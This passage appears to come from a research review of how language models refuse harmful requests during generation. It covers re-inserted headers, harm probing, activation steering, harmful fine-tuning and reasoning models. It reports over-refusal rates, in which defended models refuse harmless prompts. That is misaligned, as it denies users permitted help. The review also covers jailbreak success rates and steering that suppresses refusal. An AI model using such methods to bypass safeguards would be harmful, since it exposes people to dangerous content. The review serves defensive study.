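The strongest reason to doubt that Rethinking shows deep refusal is that the header recreates the place where the model learned to refuse. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that models are vulnerable partly because their safety decisions rely too much on information gathered in the template tokens between the request and the answer. They report that detaching safety mechanisms from the template can reduce this vulnerability. If they are right, a second header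 lets the model make the decision again at the usual place.

Re-inserting the header also removes the main obstacle to refusing mid-answer, because it closes the previous turn and the model no longer has to finish the sentence or list it was writing. The refusals that some reasoning models give at the start of their final answer are hard to interpret for the same reason.

Rethinking still rules out the explanation that refusal fails at depth because hundreds of tokens of compliance have disabled it. Inserting a header after those tokens brings refusal back, even though the harmful text remains in the context and the model can attend to all of it.

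The jailbreak results also suggest that the second header does more than repeat the first decision. In a successful jailbreak, the model doesn't refuse after the first header, but it often refuses after a later one, even though the user's message is the same. Zhang and colleagues explain that the answer reveals the harmful purpose that a disguised request can hide. On this view, the refusal depends on the answer as well as the request. Some of the gain may come from repeated checks, though, because a refusal at any one of them counts as a success for the defense.

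The header itself may not be necessary. Self-Defense, another method in the comparison, prompts the model to say whether its previous response was harmful. On Gemma 2 after 500 tokens, it detected between 95.0% and 99.2% of the harmful answers, more than Rethinking on every benchmark. So a model can also give the right verdict when asked for one. Zhang and colleagues compared the header with a newline for the classifier but report no such comparison for Rethinking. Inserting a newline or a new section heading and letting the model continue would show how much the refusals depend on starting a new turn.

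### Why the retest found more over-refusal

The original tests found few refusals of harmless requests. With Gemma 2 9B on XSTest, the rate was 6.2% for Rethinking and 0.4% for the classifier. In the retest, the three main models in *J-Anchor* refused between 38% and 48% of the XSTest prompts with Rethinking. Two of these, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, are newer than the models in the original study, but Llama 3.1 8B appears in both, so newer models can't fully explain the higher rates.

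The choice of judge matters more. The main figures come from WildGuard, and the DeepSeek judge gave much lower ones:

| Model | WildGuard, undefended | WildGuard, Rethinking | DeepSeek, undefended | DeepSeek, Rethinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6% | 40.8% | 6.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% | 37.6% | 9.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 6.0% | 48.0% | 4.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% | 25.6% | 2.8% | 12.4% |

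The judges roughly agree about the undefended models, so they must differ over the answers that Rethinking interrupted. Many of these answers may have given some help before they stopped. The DeepSeek judge had instructions to count an answer as helpful if the model genuinely tried to help, which could cover an answer that breaks off halfway.

The original 6.2% also seems to count only the refusals that the checks triggered, since the undefended Gemma 2 model already refused 14.0% of the prompts and additional checks cannot make it refuse fewer. The comparable figure in the retest is the increase over the undefended model. By the DeepSeek judge, this increase was about 5 percentage points for Llama 3.1, 10 for Gemma 4 and Qwen3, and 16 for Qwen3.5. By WildGuard, it was between 22 and 42 points. The original result is therefore in line with the lower end of the DeepSeek figures and far below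 WildGuard's.

Two choices in the retest probably raised the rate. On harmless prompts, the researchers used a broader list of refusal phrases than on harmful ones, so more continuations could trigger a stop. They also checked every 25 tokens, which allows ten checks in an answer of 256 tokens. If each check wrongly stopped 5% of harmless answers, independently of the others, ten checks would stop

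$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

of them, while two checks would stop about 10%. Real checks on one answer are not independent, so the effect should be smaller. Zhang and colleagues describe their own over-refusal tests only as using periodic checks, so it is uncertain whether the two studies differed in this respect.

Because of these choices, the retest's two main results for Rethinking also come from different procedures. The researchers inserted one header and used the original phrase list for attacks, but inserted headers repeatedly and used the broader list for harmless prompts. A user would not necessarily get both the low attack success and the high over-refusal.

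Rethinking does not seem to interrupt answers indiscriminately. In the retest, it left accuracy on the maths sets GSM8K and MATH500 unchanged for all four models. The classifier was less reliable on the two newest models, for which the researchers had to train new versions with the original code. It lowered GSM8K accuracy from 94% to 85% for Gemma 4 and to 86% for Qwen3.5. Its over-refusal rate on XSTest was 60.4% for Gemma 4 and 40.8% for Qwen3.5 when measured with WildGuard, but only 12.8% and 4.8% with the DeepSeek judge. Despite high validation accuracy, the classifier apparently did not always recognise unfamiliar harmless text.

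### Checking for harm without a new turn

Other text besides a header can bring out a judgement of harm. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a warning after writing harmful content. Their method, SafeProbing, temporarily adds the words "Note that this is" to the unfinished answer and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". This tests the model within the same answer, without starting a new turn.

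If $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are the tokens of "illegal and unethical" and $c$ is everything before them, the score is

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(d_i\mid c,d_{<i}).$$

A low score means the model assigns the phrase a high probability. The threshold is 2.0, or a typical probability of about 0.14 per token. The software checks a random 20% of the positions in the answer and replaces the answer with a fixed refusal if any score falls below the threshold.

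In the main version, the original model writes the answer and a copy of it runs the checks. The copy was fine-tuned on 900 labelled examples to predict the phrase after harmful text but not after harmless text. Averaged over seven jailbreak attacks, the share of safe outputs rose from 31.0% to 95.1% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 12.3% to 98.2% for Mistral 7B.

The results without fine-tuning show that an ordinary model already represents most of the information. On three of the attacks, the version without fine-tuning kept 90.3% of Qwen's outputs and 87.4% of Mistral's safe, compared with 93.1% and 97.8% after fine-tuning. It wrongly stopped 23 answers to harmless XSTest prompts for Qwen and 17 for Mistral, compared with 18 and 11 after fine-tuning.

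The timing of the check matters. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated jailbreak method, 26.7% of Qwen's outputs were safe without a defence. A single check at the end of the answer raised this only to 28.8%, while checking 5% of the positions during writing raised it to 93.1%. More checks give more chances to catch harmful text, but the signal also fades quickly. In one answer about identity theft, the score was 4.37 after the introduction, between 0.07 and 0.23 during the instructions, and 5.29 after a closing sentence about protecting people from such crimes.

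Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe the signal as the model's latent awareness of safety. The example suggests a more limited reading, that the score mostly reflects whether the phrase fits the last few sentences. The score also depends on the phrase's exact wording. On answers obtained with another jailbreak, "illegal and unethical" averaged 0.58 and "not allowed and harmful" averaged 4.39. At the same threshold, the second phrase would have missed more than 90% of those answers.

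Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe Mistral as weakly aligned, yet the method works about as well on it as on Qwen. The signal may therefore come partly from ordinary training text, where a model could learn that people call hacking or identity theft illegal. Running the same check on base models would show how much safety training adds, but the researchers report no such test.

SafeProbing shows that a model can express a judgement of harm in the middle of an answer, without a new header. This qualifies the claim by Zhang and colleagues that only header tokens reveal the judgement cleanly. SafeProbing doesn't show that the model would refuse at that point, because the software supplies the refusal. The warnings that inspired the method suggest that the model would not refuse, since the models that gave them acknowledged the harm only after writing the harmful content.

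## One injection, repeated injection, and models that reason first

The software in *J-Anchor* stopped harmful answers after 500 tokens, but it could correct the model at every token. A single injection might also be enough if its effect lasts, through the altered state or through the words it leads the model to write.

### Steering one pass or the whole answer

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied both kinds of steering in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks (6 of 128 in most layers). It also writes out its reasoning before it answers.

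They computed a harm direction from the prompt in the usual way, by subtracting averages, and added it at layer 10. The model's layers run from 0 to 18. To follow the effect upwards, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a state from an earlier layer. This gave the following natural-log probabilities for a refusal token:

| Layer | Unsteered | Steered at layer 10 | Change |
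|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

At layer 10, the push made the refusal token about 5.5 times ($e^{1.70}$) as likely. Kompella and Mahajan write that this gain decays within about two layers, but by their own figures nearly all of it remains at layer 12, about a third remains at layer 14, and none reaches the output. Steering several layers at once extended the gain by only one or two layers.

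This result describes fading through the layers of a single pass, not over the course of an answer. The output probability without steering is also only about 2 in 100 quadrillion, presumably because the model is about to write something else, such as the next word of its reasoning. Even a gain of 5.5 times at the output would not have produced a refusal there. The push may still have changed which other word came next, but the table doesn't show whether it did.

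Kompella and Mahajan then added the same direction at layer 10 every time the model generated a token, and measured recovery, which is the share of normally fulfilled harmful requests that the model cleanly refuses under steering. If a model normally fulfils 40 harmful requests and steering turns 26 of them into clean refusals, recovery is 26/40, or 0.65. Unlike an ordinary refusal rate, recovery excludes requests the model would have refused without steering.

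Recovery was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.78, which suggests a sample of roughly 45 requests. The same steering made the model refuse 4% of harmless requests, and recovery with a random vector of equal length was only about 0.13. The refusals therefore depend on the direction and, to a large extent, on the request.

These results show that repeated steering works, but not that repetition is necessary. One experiment measured the probability of a token, and the other measured refusals in whole answers. Neither steered the model at a single token and then let it write the rest of its answer unsteered. The repeated steering also began with the first generated token, so it doesn't test steering that starts later in the response.

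Repeated injections can cause a refusal even when no single injection makes a refusal token more likely. This may happen because the injections change the words of the reasoning, which then lead towards a refusal, or because later tokens attend to many altered states at once. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the decision develops during generation, but they do not distinguish between these two explanations.

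In a separate test of layers, recovery fell from 93% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The 80% at layer 10 differs from the 65% in the main test, probably because the two tests used different samples. A direction computed from refused and fulfilled answers was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction and caused at most one refusal in five attempts. Kwon found that a direction computed from refused and fulfilled requests also restored few refusals.

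Attention in the last layer may also work against the refusal signal. When Kompella and Mahajan halved the output of that layer's attention, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it would otherwise have fulfilled. It refused only one of 35 harmless requests and became only slightly worse at predicting text in general. As in Deng and colleagues' experiments on attention heads, weakening an opposing component brought refusals back without adding any refusal signal.

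### Answers that begin as refusals and turn harmful

If a signal only has to produce a few refusing words, the rest of the refusal depends on the model continuing from them. Base models usually continue the refusal. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, a five-word refusal opening reduced harmful output to 1% or 2%. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that often fails to continue the refusal.

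They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model for writing code, on 300 harmful coding requests paired with compliant answers. They then grouped 110 harmful requests by the probability that the fine-tuned model would begin with a refusal. Elsewhere in the study, they estimate this probability by adding up the probabilities of 22 complete refusal openings, such as a standard apology. The results were:

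| Probability of a refusal opening | Requests | Began as a refusal, then turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

In the middle group, 76% of the answers turned harmful after a refusal opening, and so did 69% even in the group with the strongest preference for refusing. In this model, the probability of the opening is therefore a poor predictor of how the answer will end.

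This result depends on the harmful fine-tuning, which seems to have weakened the model's tendency to continue a refusal while leaving its habit of opening with one largely in place. By contrast, after Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the same original model on different data, made up of general harmful instructions, the average probability of a refusal opening on another set of requests fell from 0.86 to 0.05. The table is not evidence that ordinary safety-trained models abandon their refusals this often.

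Researchers who score steering with a phrase list would count many of these answers as refusals. Anyone testing a late injection in a fine-tuned model would need to read well past the apology.

Tian and colleagues also tested ways to preserve refusals during harmful fine-tuning. Across five models and three benchmarks of harmful coding requests, the average attack success rate was 95.1% without a defence. Keeping the model's first-token probabilities close to their original values and training it on the first word of a refusal reduced the rate to 61.7%. Training on the whole refusal instead of only its first word reduced it to 23.1%. Lyu and colleagues argue that training on the later words of a refusal adds little because the model already predicts them well. Harmful fine-tuning evidently can erode that ability, which makes the later words worth training on.

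### Timing and selection for other behaviours

Researchers studying mathematical reasoning have tested a single injection at different times. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of them active at once. They found one feature in Llama 3.1 8B associated with step-by-step reasoning and strengthened it only at the first generated token.

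When the prompt told the model to answer without explanation, steering raised its accuracy on the maths set GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it reached when asked to reason step by step. In one example, the most likely first words changed from numbers and symbols to "Let", a common way to begin an explanation. A single injection can therefore have a lasting effect, probably because the model continues the explanation it has begun.

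When He and colleagues injected a single feature at later tokens, its effect dropped sharply and soon almost disappeared. With ten features, the effect weakened more gradually. A weak result from one late injection may therefore depend on what the researchers inject as well as when.

The comparison with refusal is limited, however, because some of the unsteered maths answers were only about three tokens long, so a later injection could arrive when the answer was almost over. A harmful answer with hundreds of tokens left gives the model much more room to change course.

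Choosing where to steer can also reduce the number of injections needed. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered models away from toxic language or towards fear or sadness, changing no more than a fixed share of tokens. One method steers the tokens whose states are furthest from the target behaviour. Another also factors in how far recent tokens have strayed, so it steers more often during a sustained drift than after a brief lapse.

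When steering the fewest tokens, these methods changed behaviour two to three times as much as choosing tokens at random. For fear and sadness, the method with a memory steered about half the tokens and achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of steering all of them. These experiments do not involve refusal, but they suggest that repeated steering may not be needed at every token. *J-Anchor* uses a related idea, since its corrections depend on how far the refusal scores have fallen.

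### One injection before the reasoning starts

A single injection can greatly reduce harmful output from models that reason before they answer, provided it comes at the very start. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning and answers of its R1 model. They compared each with an ordinary chat model from the same family.

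To follow the refusal signal, they took a vector $v_l$ for each layer $l$ from attention heads related to safety in the chat model. At token $t$, they calculated the average

$$S_t=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}h_{l,t}^{\top}v_l,$$

where $h_{l,t}$ is the state at that layer and token, and $L$ is the number of layers. A higher value means a stronger refusal signal. On harmful requests, the reasoning models' signals were fairly similar to those of the chat models during the prompt but dropped sharply at the first generated token. Yang and colleagues call this onset refusal collapse.

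They then added the refusal direction at that token only, which prevented most of the harmful answers on StrongREJECT. The attack success rate fell from 49.2% to 15.0% for the Qwen-based 7B model and from 37.4% to 7.4% for the Llama-based 8B model.

It is less clear that the injection worked by repairing the collapse. It was effective in both the Llama pair and the 7B Qwen pair, although the first-token gap between the reasoning model and its chat counterpart widened by 189% of the average signal strength in the Llama pair and by only 20% in the Qwen pair. Forcing the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", also reduced attack success, to 20.1% for the Qwen model and 4.5% for the Llama model. The important change may be that the reasoning starts on a different subject. The main comparison also did not include a random vector, so it doesn't show how much any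 disturbance at this token would achieve.

Yang and colleagues' results probably differ from Kwon's because of the text already present at the time of injection. When Kwon injected a refusing state at only the first position of an answer that began with "Sure, here is", the refusal rate was just 13%. Yang and colleagues injected before the model had written anything, so there was no compliant opening to counteract the injection. Their result shows that one injection can be enough at the start of the reasoning, but it doesn't show whether one would be enough halfway through.

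### Keeping, removing or rewriting the reasoning

Reasoning that a model has already written can make it harder to steer. *Beyond a Single Direction* tested this on 100 harmful requests that the same distilled Llama model normally refuses. The researchers steered away from refusal, so success means the model complied. They computed the directions at template tokens, either at the end of the user's instruction or at the end of the reasoning, and added them at all token positions.

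| Reasoning | Steering | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0% |
| Original | Direction from the end of the instruction | 39% |
| Original | Direction from the end of the reasoning | 43% |
| Removed | Direction from the end of the instruction | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Direction from the end of the instruction | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering, then reused | None | 48% |

With its original reasoning kept in place, the steered model still refused more than half of the requests, even in the best results among the layers tested. When it could write new reasoning under the same steering, it refused almost none. Steering is therefore much more effective when it can change the reasoning text as well as the internal state.

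The last row is the most direct evidence that the effect of steering can persist after the steering stops. The researchers kept the reasoning that the model had written under steering, switched the steering off and let the model write a new final answer. It complied with 48% of the requests, so the reasoning text alone preserved about half of the effect.

The researchers did not test removing the reasoning without steering, so the removal itself might explain part of the 70%. This seems unlikely, because Yin and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short in two distilled models, including this one, made them refuse more often. A larger uncertainty is whether the results apply in the opposite direction. *Beyond a Single Direction* did not test whether reasoning that favours compliance resists an added refusal signal just as strongly.

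Refusal is also harder to measure in these models. In 50 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, a list of refusal phrases detected only 36% of the refusals, while a Llama Guard safety classifier detected 84%, so they relied on the classifier.

### Where the reasoning settles the outcome

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the point at which the reasoning determines whether a model will refuse. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, they had each of four models write five separate pieces of reasoning, then five answers from each piece. In all four models, answers based on the same reasoning differed much less than answers based on different reasoning, whereas the two would have differed equally if the reasoning had no influence.

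To find where the model decides whether to refuse, the researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence and had it continue from there ten times. The outcome is still open while the model refuses in some continuations and complies in others, and is probably settled once all ten end the same way. They tested 32 requests on each of two models, DeepSeek's distilled Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety rules.

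In the distilled model, outcomes usually converged early, often after the first sentence. For a request about identity theft, the average compliance score over 15 continuations was 0.98 out of 1 when the model began by trying to work out how someone might commit the crime, but 0.00 when it began by noting that someone was asking it how to do so. In GPT-OSS-20B, outcomes converged more gradually.

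The researchers chose requests for which different reasoning led to different outcomes, so the first sentence may matter less for clearer cases. They also can't tell whether the difference between the models comes from distillation, safety training or size.

The refusal signal can still change after an early decision in the text. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict refusal from a model's internal state and applied it at each token. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal score rose gradually during the reasoning and levelled off, then fell abruptly at the template tokens that end the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. In better-aligned models, the score fell only slightly or rose at that point.

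This may not conflict with the finding by Yang and colleagues that the signal collapses at the first reasoning token, even though both studies include the same distilled models. The signal could drop at the start, recover as the model reasons about the request, and drop again before the answer. The studies also measure the signal differently. Yang and colleagues average over all layers, while Yin and colleagues use only the last layer, where the state mainly serves to predict the next word.

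### Why the start of the answer may already be late

An ordinary chat model starts with its answer, but a reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens first. In a reasoning model, an injection at the first word of the final answer is therefore early in the answer but late in the text as a whole.

The reasoning may largely settle whether the model complies before the final answer begins. Once the reasoning was fixed, GPT-OSS-20B's compliance scores had an average standard deviation of only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. A refusal signal added to the final answer would have to overcome the conclusions already reached in the reasoning. For models that reason first, researchers should therefore measure injection depth from the first reasoning token and report separately where the final answer begins.

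However, token counts alone do not show how deep a refusal signal reaches, because the model also starts afresh when its reasoning ends. Several of the models that Struppek and colleagues tested often refused at that point despite harmful reasoning. Steering there may work for the same reason that a second assistant header does. A test that more closely resembles refusal in mid-answer would let the model reason towards compliance for several hundred tokens, then add the signal once in the middle of a sentence. A second condition would keep adding the signal from that point onwards. None of these studies on reasoning models compares these two conditions.
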